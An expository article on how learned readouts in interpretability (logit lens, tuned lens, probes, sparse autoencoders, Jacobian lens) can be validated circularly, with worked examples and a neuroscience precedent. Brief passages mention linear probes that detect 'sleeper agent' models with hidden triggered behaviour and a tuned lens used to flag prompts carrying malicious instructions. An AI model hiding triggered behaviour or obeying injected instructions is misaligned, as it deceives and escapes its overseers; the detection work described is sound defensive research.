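# Circular validation of learned readouts in neural network interpretability

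## What makes the validation of a learned readout circular?

A neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate lists of numbers. Training, rather than a programmer, determines what those numbers represent, and it doesn't produce an explanation of them. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to work out what the numbers represent and how the network computes with them. Many of its methods depend on learned readouts, which are decoders that researchers train to turn a network's internal numbers into something a person can read, such as a word, a label, a list of features or a sentence.

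A readout can be wrong, so researchers have to validate it, often by measuring how closely it reproduces the network's outputs or internal numbers. But some readouts pass this check whether or not the structure they indicate exists.

### Inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, stress that the updates are additive. Write h₀ for the starting vector and u₁, u₂ and so on for what each layer adds. After six layers the stream holds

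h₆ = h₀ + u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ + u₅ + u₆.

An activation, such as h₆, is the vector of numbers that a network computes at a given layer and token position. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. These probabilities are the model's output distribution over the next token.

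To compare two such forecasts, researchers use KL divergence. For a model's distribution p and a readout's distribution q it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)],

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two are equal and grows when q gives little probability to tokens that p favors. Take a vocabulary of two words, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a readout that gives each 0.5. The divergence is then about 0.53 bits. Only the two distributions appear in the formula; how either of them came about does not.

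### The kinds of readout

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, covers all the main families of readouts. The simplest are lenses. A logit lens applies the unembedding to an intermediate layer, as if the model had stopped there, and needs no training. A tuned lens adds an affine map (a matrix and a bias vector) before the unembedding, trained to bring the output close to the model's final output distribution.

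A probe is a classifier that predicts a chosen property, such as whether a word is a noun, from an activation. It learns from labels that a person or a dataset supplies. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reconstruct an activation accurately as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this training does not require the directions to be understandable to a person.

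A verbalizer is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. Some verbalizers learn from example questions and answers about activations. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a second model turns the description back into a vector, and training rewards the verbalizer when that vector is close to the original activation.

An agreement score measures how closely a readout, or a reconstruction built from it, matches the model's own outputs or activations. For a tuned lens, this is usually the KL divergence. For SAEs and NLAs, it is often the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for an exact reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation. A probe's accuracy differs slightly because the labels need not come from the model, but the argument that follows also applies to it, almost unchanged.

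### Four things a readout might show

Suppose a language model has just read "17 + 25 =", and a readout at the equals sign, six layers in, returns 42. A researcher might offer this result in support of any of four claims:

- Predictability: it is possible to predict 42 from the activation.
- Presence: the activation already contains 42. The model has done the sum by layer six, and the readout did not do it.
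- Form: the model stores 42 in the way the readout reports, for instance as one direction that stands for 42, and not as a 4 for the tens and a 2 for the units.
- Use: later layers take this 42 and produce the answer from it.

Words like "encodes" and "represents" cover all four claims, so it is easy to confuse them. But one claim can be true when another is false, and for predictability and use there is a short proof of this. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026), an audit of a benchmark for drone footage, gives definitions that also apply to language models. A family of readouts decodes a quantity M from an activation if some member of the family predicts M with an average error below a chosen tolerance. A model uses M if forcing M to a different value changes the distribution of its outputs. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates, M and Z, and the model's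 output is the sign of Z. A readout that copies M predicts it perfectly, so any family containing that readout decodes M, but the model does not use M because changing M never changes the output.

Presence is harder to define. Su and Zhang define encoding through mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Any non-trivial correlation meets this definition, which makes it very easy to meet. An activation that holds only 17 and 25 has full information about their sum, product, difference, and anything else that can be computed from the two numbers. Barez and colleagues draw the distinction that interpretability needs here, between a property that can be computed from an activation and one that the activation encodes. A flexible readout can do the computation itself, and there is no sharp test for whether it has done so in a given case. A common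 compromise is to ask how simple a readout can be and still succeed.

A poor score can also mislead. In Su and Zhang's example, an activation holds only M², where M is a random number with a bell-shaped distribution, mean zero and variance one. The activation narrows M down to two values but doesn't reveal its sign, so the prediction that minimizes squared error is always zero. The average squared error is then 1, the same as for the best prediction made without the activation.

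Form fails for a different reason. Many decompositions rebuild the same vector. The vector (3, 4) is three steps along one axis plus four along the other, but it is also five steps along the single direction (0.6, 0.8). Both descriptions are exact, but the second is sparser, so a method that rewards sparsity will return it however the network produced the vector. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that SAE features do not form a unique decomposition of a model's activity. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) distinguishes recovering a plausible sparse decomposition from showing that the model uses it.

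The gap between what a probe can decode and what a network uses appears in real networks as well as in two-coordinate examples. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a linear probe trained on the final layer to predict the right answer in trials where a language model had chosen the wrong one. In one condition the probe was correct 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate, so the information it picked up had not determined the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in vision models that count objects. At the final layer, probes could recover the count from the positions that correspond to the objects, but swapping in activations from another input at those positions no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the swap did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. Hu and colleagues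 cite similar work on human vision, in which researchers could decode an object's category across much of the visual system, but only a subset of those signals predicted how people categorized what they saw.

### Where the circle is

Of the four claims, an agreement score directly tests only predictability. If a tuned lens has a low KL divergence at layer six, a matrix and a bias vector can turn that layer's activation into something close to the model's final prediction. If an SAE explains most of the variance, a few dictionary entries are enough to rebuild most of the activation. If an NLA has a high score, its text contains enough information for the second model to approximately reconstruct the activation. Šekrst and Geld argue that a sentence can make this reconstruction possible while being wrong about what the activation does. In a toy NLA built for *Train the Model, Not the Reader*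 (2026), where the experimenters knew the true content, the test did not separate true statements from false ones.

An agreement score supports a claim about presence, form or use only if the readout would not have scored as well were the claim false. This condition sometimes holds, but validation is circular when researchers offer an agreement score as evidence of structure and the score would be nearly as high without that structure. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) gives a very similar definition for studies of the brain, in which an analysis is circular if it tests a model in a way that almost invariably accepts it, and then accepts the model because of that test. Rubinov ties this to a rule from the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo, "bad evidence, no test".

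Training a readout on the model's own outputs does not make its validation circular if the claim is only that those outputs can be predicted. Someone who wants an early forecast of what a model will output should train on exactly that, and close agreement on new inputs is then the right evidence. The same applies to detection. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The probes achieved an AUROC above 99%, so a randomly chosen triggered input outscored a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Such a probe can serve as an alarm even if nobody knows how the model stores its hidden policy. It would be an error, however, to cite the AUROC to show that the model has a concept of defection at that layer and acts on it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this an "estimand/claim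 mismatch", meaning that the quantity researchers measured is not the one their claim is about.

### An illustration in probabilities

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a researcher starts from even odds on whether a reported structure exists, and the readout then gets a good score. Let a be the probability of a good score if the structure exists, and b the probability of a good score if it does not. Bayes' rule gives

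P(structure | good score) = a / (a + b).

| a (structure exists) | b (no structure) | Belief after a good score | Belief after a poor score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% | 33% |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 53% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 90% | 5% |

If the probability of a good score is 0.95 when the structure is real and b = 0.90 when it is not, a good score raises belief in the structure from 50% to about 51%. Improving the decoder until real structure guarantees a good score barely helps, since belief still rises only to 53%. Lowering b to 0.10 instead raises belief to about 90%. With the original probabilities, a poor score would have changed belief more than a good one, so agreement still has some value for rejecting bad readouts.

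Repeating a weak test helps little. Suppose a good score has probability 0.95 if the readout is correct and 0.90 if it is wrong. Matching the evidence from one good score on a test where those probabilities are 0.95 and 0.10 would take about 42 independent good scores, and scores from similar decoders on the same model are far from independent. In practice, an agreement score reported by itself leaves b, the probability of a good score if the readout is wrong, unknown.

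An experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, which Šekrst and Geld take as their standard, illustrates a small b. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found a feature associated with Texas active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". That answer would have been a surprising coincidence if the Texas feature had been an artifact of the readout. The experiment has limits, because the features belonged to a substitute network that the researchers had trained to imitate the model. But the answer came from the real model, so the check kept some independence from the explanation.

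### Where invented structure comes from, and why fresh data does not remove it

A readout can score well even when the structure is not in the network's activations, if the readout has enough capacity to compute that structure itself. In the arithmetic example, the readout may have learned to add. Barez and colleagues cite an extreme result by Sutter and colleagues, in which a sufficiently complex mapping could match even a randomly initialized network to a causal model of interest. Control tasks, which give a probe random labels to learn, are one attempt to measure this capacity.

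Regularities in the data are another source of circularity. Word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe that has learned only frequency can appear to have found grammar. A verbalizer can exploit broader regularities. It may reconstruct the prompt from the activation and then infer a plausible description from that prompt, as a reader would, without reporting anything the model computed.

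The architecture can also supply structure. The sum for h₆ above still includes the starting vector h₀, so even a network with random weights carries information about the current word up through its layers, along with some information about every property correlated with that word.

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to test the decoder on held-out data, which was not used to train it. This detects overfitting, where a decoder memorizes accidents of its training examples and then fails on new ones. But all three of these sources are present in held-out data too. A readout that has learned to add will add new numbers correctly, words that are frequent in the training set are mostly frequent in the test set, and the residual stream is a sum for every input. A circular score can therefore remain high on held-out data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a probe on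 a randomly initialized copy of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews with nontrivial accuracy under cross-validation, which scores each example with a probe that was not trained on it.

A related problem, which statisticians call non-identifiability, is that several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well. More data of the same kind does not solve this problem either. In the example of the vector (3, 4), both decompositions would fit a thousand more vectors along the same line exactly as well as they fit the first.

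### The precedent in neuroscience

Neuroscientists encountered a version of this problem earlier. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues described "double dipping", which means using the same data to select what to analyze and then to analyze it. They reviewed 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 57 of them (42%). Another 20 papers gave too little detail to judge. The researchers did not conclude that the main claims of all 57 papers were wrong, since some of the distortions might have been small or irrelevant to those claims.

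Their main demonstration shows how large the distortion can get. Volunteers in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the data to pick out the voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) that differed between any two conditions, then split the data into one half for training a classifier and one half for testing it. The classifier could apparently decode both the kind of object and the judgment task with more than 90% accuracy. They ran the same analysis on output from a random number generator and got equivalent results. When they chose the voxels on independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real data, decoding of the task also fell to chance, while decoding of the object's category dropped to about 75% but remained significant.

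Independent data solved the problem in that case because the false result came from noise. Voxels that fit one dataset by luck will not fit another. Rubinov calls this circular analysis of noise, and contrasts it with circular analysis of knowledge, in which a researcher tests a new idea against a null model that is too weak because it omits existing knowledge. Rubinov's toy example is "cosmicity", the resemblance of a complex system to the universe. The human brain has high cosmicity because it contains billions of nested, interacting elements spread through space. If the null model omits what biologists already know about how neural circuits are built, cosmicity will almost always be significant, however many new brains researchers scan. Rubinov estimates that problems of this type have affected more than three thousand studies of brain networks over a decade.

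The circular validation of readouts is much closer to cosmicity than to double dipping. Interpretability researchers already know that decoders are flexible, that language is full of regularities and that the residual stream carries words forward. A good score is not a discovery if these facts would produce it anyway. Rubinov's remedy is to generate comparison data that match everything already known but are otherwise as random as possible, then test whether the new feature still stands out. For a learned readout, this means finding a comparison that keeps the decoder, the data and the architecture, and removes only the structure being tested.

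## How is a tuned lens trained, and what does its agreement with the model show?

A tuned lens is trained to minimize the KL divergence between its prediction and the model's final output, and researchers usually cite this same measure as evidence. That alone doesn't make the evidence circular. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and gave a serious defense of its training target. The defense is partly right, and looking first at the simpler tool that the tuned lens was meant to repair helps show which part.

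### The logit lens and its failures

The logit lens dates from 2020, when a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist tried it on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, in the post *interpreting GPT*. For a model with L layers, the real output and the logit lens's reading of layer six are

model output = softmax(U · norm(h₆ + u₇ + u₈ + … + u_L))

logit lens at layer 6 = softmax(U · norm(h₆)),

where U is the unembedding and norm is the model's final normalization step, which rescales the vector. The lens simply sets everything that the later layers add to zero.

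The readings often made sense. After the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", the middle layers of GPT-2 gave "autoreceptor", and later layers moved to the correct "autoregressive". nostalgebraist offered two reasons why the logit lens works. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the easiest thing to learn is to leave most of the vector unchanged. Training also usually penalizes large weights, which favors many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason guarantees that the lens will work. nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating its vectors at every layer, and the logit lens would then return nonsense even though no information had been lost.

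In 2021, nostalgebraist found that the logit lens fails on GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. Keeping the model's last layer as part of the lens only partly helped. On one passage that Belrose and colleagues show for GPT-Neo-2.7B, even this extended lens gives nothing interpretable before layer 21. On two other open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction in more than half the layers is often the word the model has just read, which is rarely a plausible next word.

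The logit lens is also biased. Belrose and colleagues measure the bias by averaging the lens's probability for each token over a large body of text, doing the same for the model's final output, and taking the KL divergence between the two averages. The divergence is about 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which is about 75 times larger, differ by only 0.0068 bits. Anyone who knows the direction of the bias can predict which tokens will gain probability by the last layer, but a rational believer's changes of mind can't be predicted in advance. Belrose and colleagues therefore conclude that the lens's successive readings can't be treated as a belief that the model updates on evidence.

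Low bias is a weak requirement, though, because a readout that ignored the activation and always returned the model's average output distribution would have zero bias.

### The translator

Belrose and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. First, the updates from later layers are not zero on average, so deleting them removes a constant offset that the network may rely on. Adding a learned vector b restores it. Second, representations drift: the directions and scales that carry information change from layer to layer. In Pythia 12B, for example, layer 4 introduces two dimensions with so much variance that they dominate the statistics of every layer after it. A learned matrix A corrects for drift by mapping one layer's coordinates to those that the unembedding expects. With both corrections, the lens for layer six is

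tuned lens at layer 6 = softmax(U · norm(A₆h₆ + b₆)).

The pair A₆ and b₆ is the translator for that layer. Training leaves the model itself untouched and adjusts only the translator, to minimize

average over text of KL(model's final output ‖ tuned lens at layer 6).

Researchers call this a distillation loss because a small system learns from a larger one's full probability distribution instead of from single correct answers.

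Training a tuned lens takes little compute. Each translator starts as the identity, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens. Training then runs for 250 steps of gradient descent on 262,144 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens in total. Where possible, the text came from the validation set of the model's own training corpus, with a separate part held back for evaluation. For the largest GPT-2, whose activations have 1,600 entries, a translator contains about 2.6 million numbers. A new unembedding for each layer would contain about 80 million, and Belrose and colleagues found that training these took longer and often gave worse predictions. A machine with eight GPUs could fit every layer's translator in under an hour.

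The tuned lens agreed with the model clearly better than the logit lens did. Across models of up to 20 billion parameters, it predicted text better and had much lower bias, and it worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A translator trained on one layer usually worked on neighboring layers with only a modest loss. Translators also still worked after the model was trained further. Belrose and colleagues fitted a lens to LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from it. The transferred lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than a lens trained directly on Vicuna.

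They also used the lens to detect prompts with a malicious instruction added. On Pythia 12B, a standard anomaly detector given the lens's readings across layers did this with perfect or near-perfect accuracy on five of nine tasks. A baseline that used only the middle layer's activations did equally well on those five, so the lens was not essential. They also counted how many layers pass before the lens's top prediction stops changing. This count correlated with how late in training the model had learned each example, and on eight of eleven tasks the correlation was stronger than for the same count made with the logit lens. Like the probes for sleeper agents, both uses require only that the readings predict the property of interest.

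### Why the model's own output is the target

A probe can learn information that the network doesn't encode. Suppose an experimenter trains a probe to predict the masses of planets, using labels from an encyclopedia. The probe can learn to map the name "Mars" to a mass even if the language model has never learned any planet's mass, and its accuracy will then come from the encyclopedia's labels.

A tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output distributions, including the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that Mars is green, the lens learns to predict green too. Belrose and colleagues therefore argue that the lens has no incentive to learn "extra information over and above what the model has learned". The design supports their argument. The translator can only apply a linear map and add a constant, its result has to pass through the model's own unembedding, and the same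 translator has to serve every input at its layer, so it can't build a special answer for each prompt.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), a study of how language models predict random sequences, states the argument more strongly than earlier work, as a guarantee that the lens "cannot learn information beyond what the model has already computed".

The word "already" is a problem because the targets come from the end of the network, after every layer has run, while a reading at layer six is supposed to describe the state of the computation at layer six. Just as a probe trained on encyclopedia labels can bring in knowledge from outside the model, a tuned lens at layer six can bring in knowledge from layers seven to L. Training encourages this, because the loss falls whenever the translator reproduces something the later layers would have done. FAR and EleutherAI's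 *Tuned Lens*, the software's documentation, more modestly describes a reading as "the best prediction that can be made" from the intermediate state, which leaves open whether the model or the translator makes that prediction.

### A planet in the activation, a color in the readout

An invented example shows how strong this reward can be. Suppose that half the prompts in a dataset put "Mars" into the activation at layer six and half put "Earth", and that layer six stores nothing else relevant. Later layers look up the planet's color. The model then answers "red" for Mars and "blue" for Earth with probability 0.9, and gives the other color 0.1. The vocabulary has 1,000 tokens. If a lens gives probability r to the model's preferred color and w to the other one, its loss on a prompt is

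0.9 log₂(0.9 / r) + 0.1 log₂(0.1 / w) bits.

| What the lens reports at layer six | Loss in bits |
|---|---|
| The correct planet with probability 0.9, the rest spread evenly | 12.8 |
| All 1,000 tokens equally likely | 9.5 |
| Red and blue at 0.5 each, whatever the input | 0.53 |
| The model's preferred color at 0.9, the other at 0.1 | 0 |

A lens that outputs a color scores best, although layer six stores no color. A lens that outputs the planet, which layer six does store, scores worse than one that guesses uniformly. If the logit lens read the planet correctly, training would start from that reading and move the tuned lens away from it.

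The winning translator is simple to build. Suppose one coordinate of the activation represents the planet, with +1 for Mars and −1 for Earth. The matrix must turn that coordinate into a score difference of about 2.2 between red and blue, since the odds should be nine to one and e^2.2 is about 9. The bias vector raises the scores of both colors far above those of the other 998 tokens. A softmax never gives a token exactly zero probability, so the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it. The matrix now contains the association between Mars and red, and a real translator can hold a great many such associations.

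One can compute the color from the layer-six activation, just as one can compute 42 from 17 and 25. But a researcher who takes the lens's output of "red" at that layer as a sign that the model has already retrieved the color is mistaken about what the activation contains, and the KL divergence does not reveal the mistake.

The restriction to affine maps gives some protection. Suppose we ask for the planet's own color in some prompts and for the other planet's color in others. The right answer depends on the combination of planet and question, and no weighted sum of the two gives the right color in all four cases. Setting the normalization step aside, a lens that succeeded on all four would be good evidence that the model had combined the planet and the question by layer six. So a tuned lens can provide evidence about presence when an affine map could not do the remaining computation, but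 not when that computation is a simple lookup.

In the third row of the table, going from a uniform guess to a constant forecast removes about 94% of the loss, even though the constant forecast doesn't use the activation. A low KL divergence therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a lens whose matrix is zero and whose output depends only on its bias vector.

### Frequent words, English words and better-than-model forecasts

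That constant forecast complicates a prominent finding about real models. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied tuned lenses to four open models and found that the first layers favor very common tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens make up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer, compared with about a third in the final output. They interpret this as the model making statistical guesses early on and refining them later. With the logit lens, however, rare tokens rank highest in the early layers.

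Their explanation is that a common word is the best guess when there is little information about the context, but this is also true of the translator. If an activation contained no information about the context, training would push the translator toward the average output distribution, whose top token is always a common one. The ten most frequent tokens would then make up 100% of top predictions. The actual figure is lower, which suggests that the first layer contains some usable information but not much. It doesn't show whether the layer also contains a guess.

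Gupta and colleagues tested whether the lens itself makes common words dominate the early-layer predictions. They note that common words dominate only in early layers, although every layer's lens has the same loss, and that each token's average probability under the lens matches the final output. Both would also be true if the translator fell back on averages when the activation gave it little information. In a stronger third test, they retrained a lens with the contribution of the word "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers. This counts against the idea that the loss simply overweights common words, but it doesn't show whether early layers encode "the" as a prediction or just give the translator too little information to make a better one.

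Translation provides an example similar to the planet one. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked whether Llama-2, a model trained mostly on English, uses English as an intermediate step when it works between other languages. When the model translates the French word "fleur" into Chinese, it outputs the correct Chinese character, but the logit lens shows the English "flower" in the middle layers. Over many such prompts, the probability of the English word rises sharply around the middle of the network and then falls, and the Chinese word becomes more probable than the English one in roughly the last five layers.

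Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because its training would "optimize away" the English words they were looking for in the middle layers. When the model's final output is Chinese, the loss treats "flower" as an error at every layer. They also don't take the logit lens's English readouts as evidence that the model literally translates into English first. They interpret the middle layers as representing concepts that lie closer to English words than to words of other languages. Barez and colleagues also worry that the tuned lens may hide intermediate steps by aligning intermediate activations with the final prediction. The Jacobian lens of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* replaces the fitted matrix with an average derivative, so it isn't trained against the model's outputs.

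For images, too, training on outputs does not seem to make readings more interpretable. *LatentLens* (2026) compares several lenses on language models connected to image encoders, at the positions that hold parts of an image. The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points for one of four model pairs and did worse for the other three. Undertraining may be part of the reason, since these translators were trained on only about 1.15 million image tokens, far fewer than in the original recipe, but the loss also does not reward describing the image.

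The best evidence for the strengthened version of the defense comes from cases where an intermediate reading is more accurate than the model's final output. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, the researchers gave six open models long sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes whose hidden state sets the odds of each symbol. The researchers knew the correct odds at every step. At early and middle layers, a tuned lens trained on a model's own outputs came closer to those odds than the final output did. Because the lens was trained without the correct odds, the researchers concluded that the model forms a near-optimal prediction early and that later layers move away from it.

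This may be what happens, but it does not follow from the lens result. A lens trained to imitate a model can average out the model's errors. Suppose the correct probability of "red" after "Mars" is 0.8, and the model's output varies between 0.9 and 0.7 for reasons that layer six doesn't encode. The lens minimizes its loss by predicting the average, 0.8. It is then exactly right, while the model is off by about 0.05 bits on average, even though layer six still encodes only the planet. In the actual experiment, the researchers fitted each lens on a fifth of the positions in ten sequences and tested it on the rest of the same sequences. The translator could therefore have learned the odds of the process that generated those sequences from the model's outputs. Linear probes also recovered the probabilities of the hidden states from the activations, and a fixed formula converts these into the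 odds of the next symbol. The activation could hold the probabilities, and the translator could have learned something close to the formula.

A result from Belrose and colleagues can be read in the same two ways. They gave BLOOM and GPT-Neo models prompts whose worked examples had wrong answers. The lens's accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one. The models may have had the right answer and then overridden it, or the translator, which was fitted on ordinary text, may have predicted what usually follows from an early state when the later layers were doing something unusual.

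### What the causal checks establish

Besides measuring agreement, Belrose and colleagues intervened on the model to test whether it and the lens depend on the same directions in the activation.

In their first method, causal basis extraction, an optimizer searches for the direction whose erasure most changes the lens's output, measured by KL divergence, then for the most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. The researchers erased a direction by replacing the activation's component along it with the average value over the dataset, because setting it to zero could have pushed the network into a state it never normally reaches. They then erased the same directions in the model itself, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the final output changed.

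At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the Spearman correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. This correlation compares rankings and is 1 when they are identical. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. The model was slightly more sensitive overall, since erasing even the least influential directions changed its output by at least 0.002 bits.

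The second check tests whether the lens's and the model's outputs also change in the same way. In Pythia 160M, the researchers took the ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced the activation's components along them with those from a different, randomly chosen input. They recorded how the lens's and the model's probabilities changed, then computed the cosine similarity between the two changes on a logarithmic scale, giving less weight to rare tokens. This similarity, which they call stimulus-response alignment, is 1 when both changes are in exactly the same direction. It rose toward the later layers, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

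These checks could have failed. Suppose the activation at layer six encoded the planet along two separate directions, and the later layers used only the first. A lens that used the second would have an equally low KL divergence, but erasing that direction would ruin the lens's forecasts without changing the model's answers. Belrose and colleagues looked for this pattern and did not find it. Their result is good evidence that the tuned lens relies on directions that the model also relies on, and agreement alone could not have provided that evidence.

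The checks can't distinguish a layer that stores the planet from one that stores the color. With the translator that turns Mars into red, erasing the planet direction leaves the lens at 50:50, and if the model then has no information about which planet was in its input, its answer should go to 50:50 as well. Replacing Mars's value with Earth's moves both outputs from red to blue by the same amount, for an alignment of 1. Both checks give perfect results, as they would if layer six had stored the color.

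Belrose and colleagues also found evidence, without using the tuned lens, that layers improve a prediction step by step. In Pythia 6.9B, they compared each layer's update with the gradient of the prediction error, the direction in which the error increases fastest. At every layer, the update had a component against the gradient at least 95% of the time. The cosine similarities were far larger than chance would give, but their absolute values never exceeded 0.05, so at most 0.25% of an update's squared length lay along the gradient. Layers could therefore also be doing much that isn't yet a prediction of the next token.

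Gupta and colleagues found another kind of support. They took an activation from a model that was judging the sentiment of a sentence and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when they did this at early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at later ones. In three of four models, the switch came close to the layer at which the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options on top. The exception was Llama3-8B, which shows that the test could contradict the lens. However, the activation might cause the switch even if it encodes only that the task is to judge sentiment, with later layers supplying the words.

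The tuned lens did less well at picking a layer in a study of steering, in which researchers add a direction to the residual stream to change the model's output. For each lens, Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, steered Gemma-2-2B at the layer where that lens most often gave the right answer. The table compares the effect of steering at that layer with the effect at the best of all 26 layers.

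| Type of question | Layer chosen by logit lens | Layer chosen by tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 100% | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 100% | −2% |
| Sequence | 100% | 47% |
| Word transformation | 99.7% | 88% |
| Geography | 0.1% | 100% |

The tuned lens detected concepts two to five layers earlier than the logit lens, but for most types of question its best layer was a poor place to steer. Billa explains that steering acts through the model's own output step, which the logit lens copies and the tuned lens alters. The result would also fit a translator that does part of the later layers' computation. However, geography questions showed the opposite pattern, and the evidence covers only five types of question in one model.

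To test whether layer six holds the planet or the color, an engineer could leave that layer unchanged and edit the facts stored in later layers so that Mars leads to green. If layer six holds only the planet, the model will now answer "green", but the translator trained before the edit will still give "red" because its matrix contains that association. If layer six has already retrieved the color, the model won't use the edited fact and will still answer "red".

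## Does the tuned lens skip the intermediate steps of a computation?

If a translator can turn a stored planet into a color, a tuned lens might show the answer to a question at layers where the model has only reached an intermediate step. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for this by giving Claude models prompts with a known intermediate concept. They compared the tuned lens, the logit lens and a new readout, the Jacobian lens. The tuned lens matched the model's output best at every layer but revealed the fewest intermediate concepts.

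### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is based on a question about cause and effect. If the activation at layer six changed slightly, how would the vector at the end of the network change? For a small enough change δ, the answer is approximately linear:

change in the final vector ≈ J · δ.

J is the Jacobian, a matrix in which each entry is the rate at which one coordinate of the final vector changes with one coordinate of the activation. Transformers pass information from each token to later ones, so a change at position t also affects the final vectors at later positions t′, and each pair of positions has its own Jacobian.

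On a single prompt, these derivatives partly reflect what the model happens to be doing with a concept there. To find what the concept generally leads the model to write, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the derivatives over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. Within each sequence they averaged over every position t and every t′ from t onward:

J₆ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h₆,t

The result is one square matrix for each layer, and the readout is

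Jacobian lens at layer 6 = softmax(U · norm(J₆h₆)).

The formula uses J₆ in place of the tuned lens's trained matrix A₆ and has no bias vector. Replacing J₆ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Researchers compute J₆ with backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in a neural network, rather than training it to improve its predictions. They mainly choose which text and positions to average over. Averaging over as few as ten sequences was enough to beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens at finding intermediate concepts.

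Each row of the matrix U · J₆ corresponds to one token in the vocabulary and is a direction in activation space. Moving the activation slightly along the row for "spider" raises that token's score, on average, at this position or a later one. Researchers can therefore use the same direction to read a concept, remove it or replace it with another.

*J-Space* (2026), an explainer published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. After the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens shows "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21, and the spider concept ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24 before "legs" and "claws" replace it.

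### Why a derivative might leave out later computation

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, for a public review of the work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda explains the difference between the two lenses as one between regression and differentiation. A regression predicts what the final layer will probably contain, given that the concept of basketball is active now, so its best prediction includes whatever later layers usually compute from basketball. A derivative measures which words would become more likely if the concept were very slightly stronger. Such a small change doesn't set off any new computation in later layers, so the reading doesn't include the later associations.

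Nanda describes the tuned lens as a regression from one residual-stream vector to another, whereas Belrose and colleagues trained theirs on output probabilities. The argument still applies, because both targets train the map to reproduce what later layers do.

In the planet example, one coordinate of the activation is +1 for Mars and −1 for Earth, and later layers turn it into a score difference of 2.2 or −2.2 between "red" and "blue". Suppose the difference rises from −2.2 to 2.2 as the coordinate goes from −0.5 to 0.5 and is constant elsewhere. The derivative is then zero at both planets, although a straight line fitted through the data has a slope of 2.2. The table adds two variations.

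| Values of the coordinate | Response of later layers | Slope of fitted line | Average derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | Switch | 2.2 | 0 |
| +1 or −1 | Straight line | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Bell curve around 0, variance 1 | Switch | 1.7 | 1.7 |

In the example with the switch and two planets, the tuned lens contains the link between Mars and red, unlike the Jacobian lens. "Mars" can still appear in the Jacobian lens because the residual stream carries it forward. At a single token position, the Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the derivatives of what later layers add.

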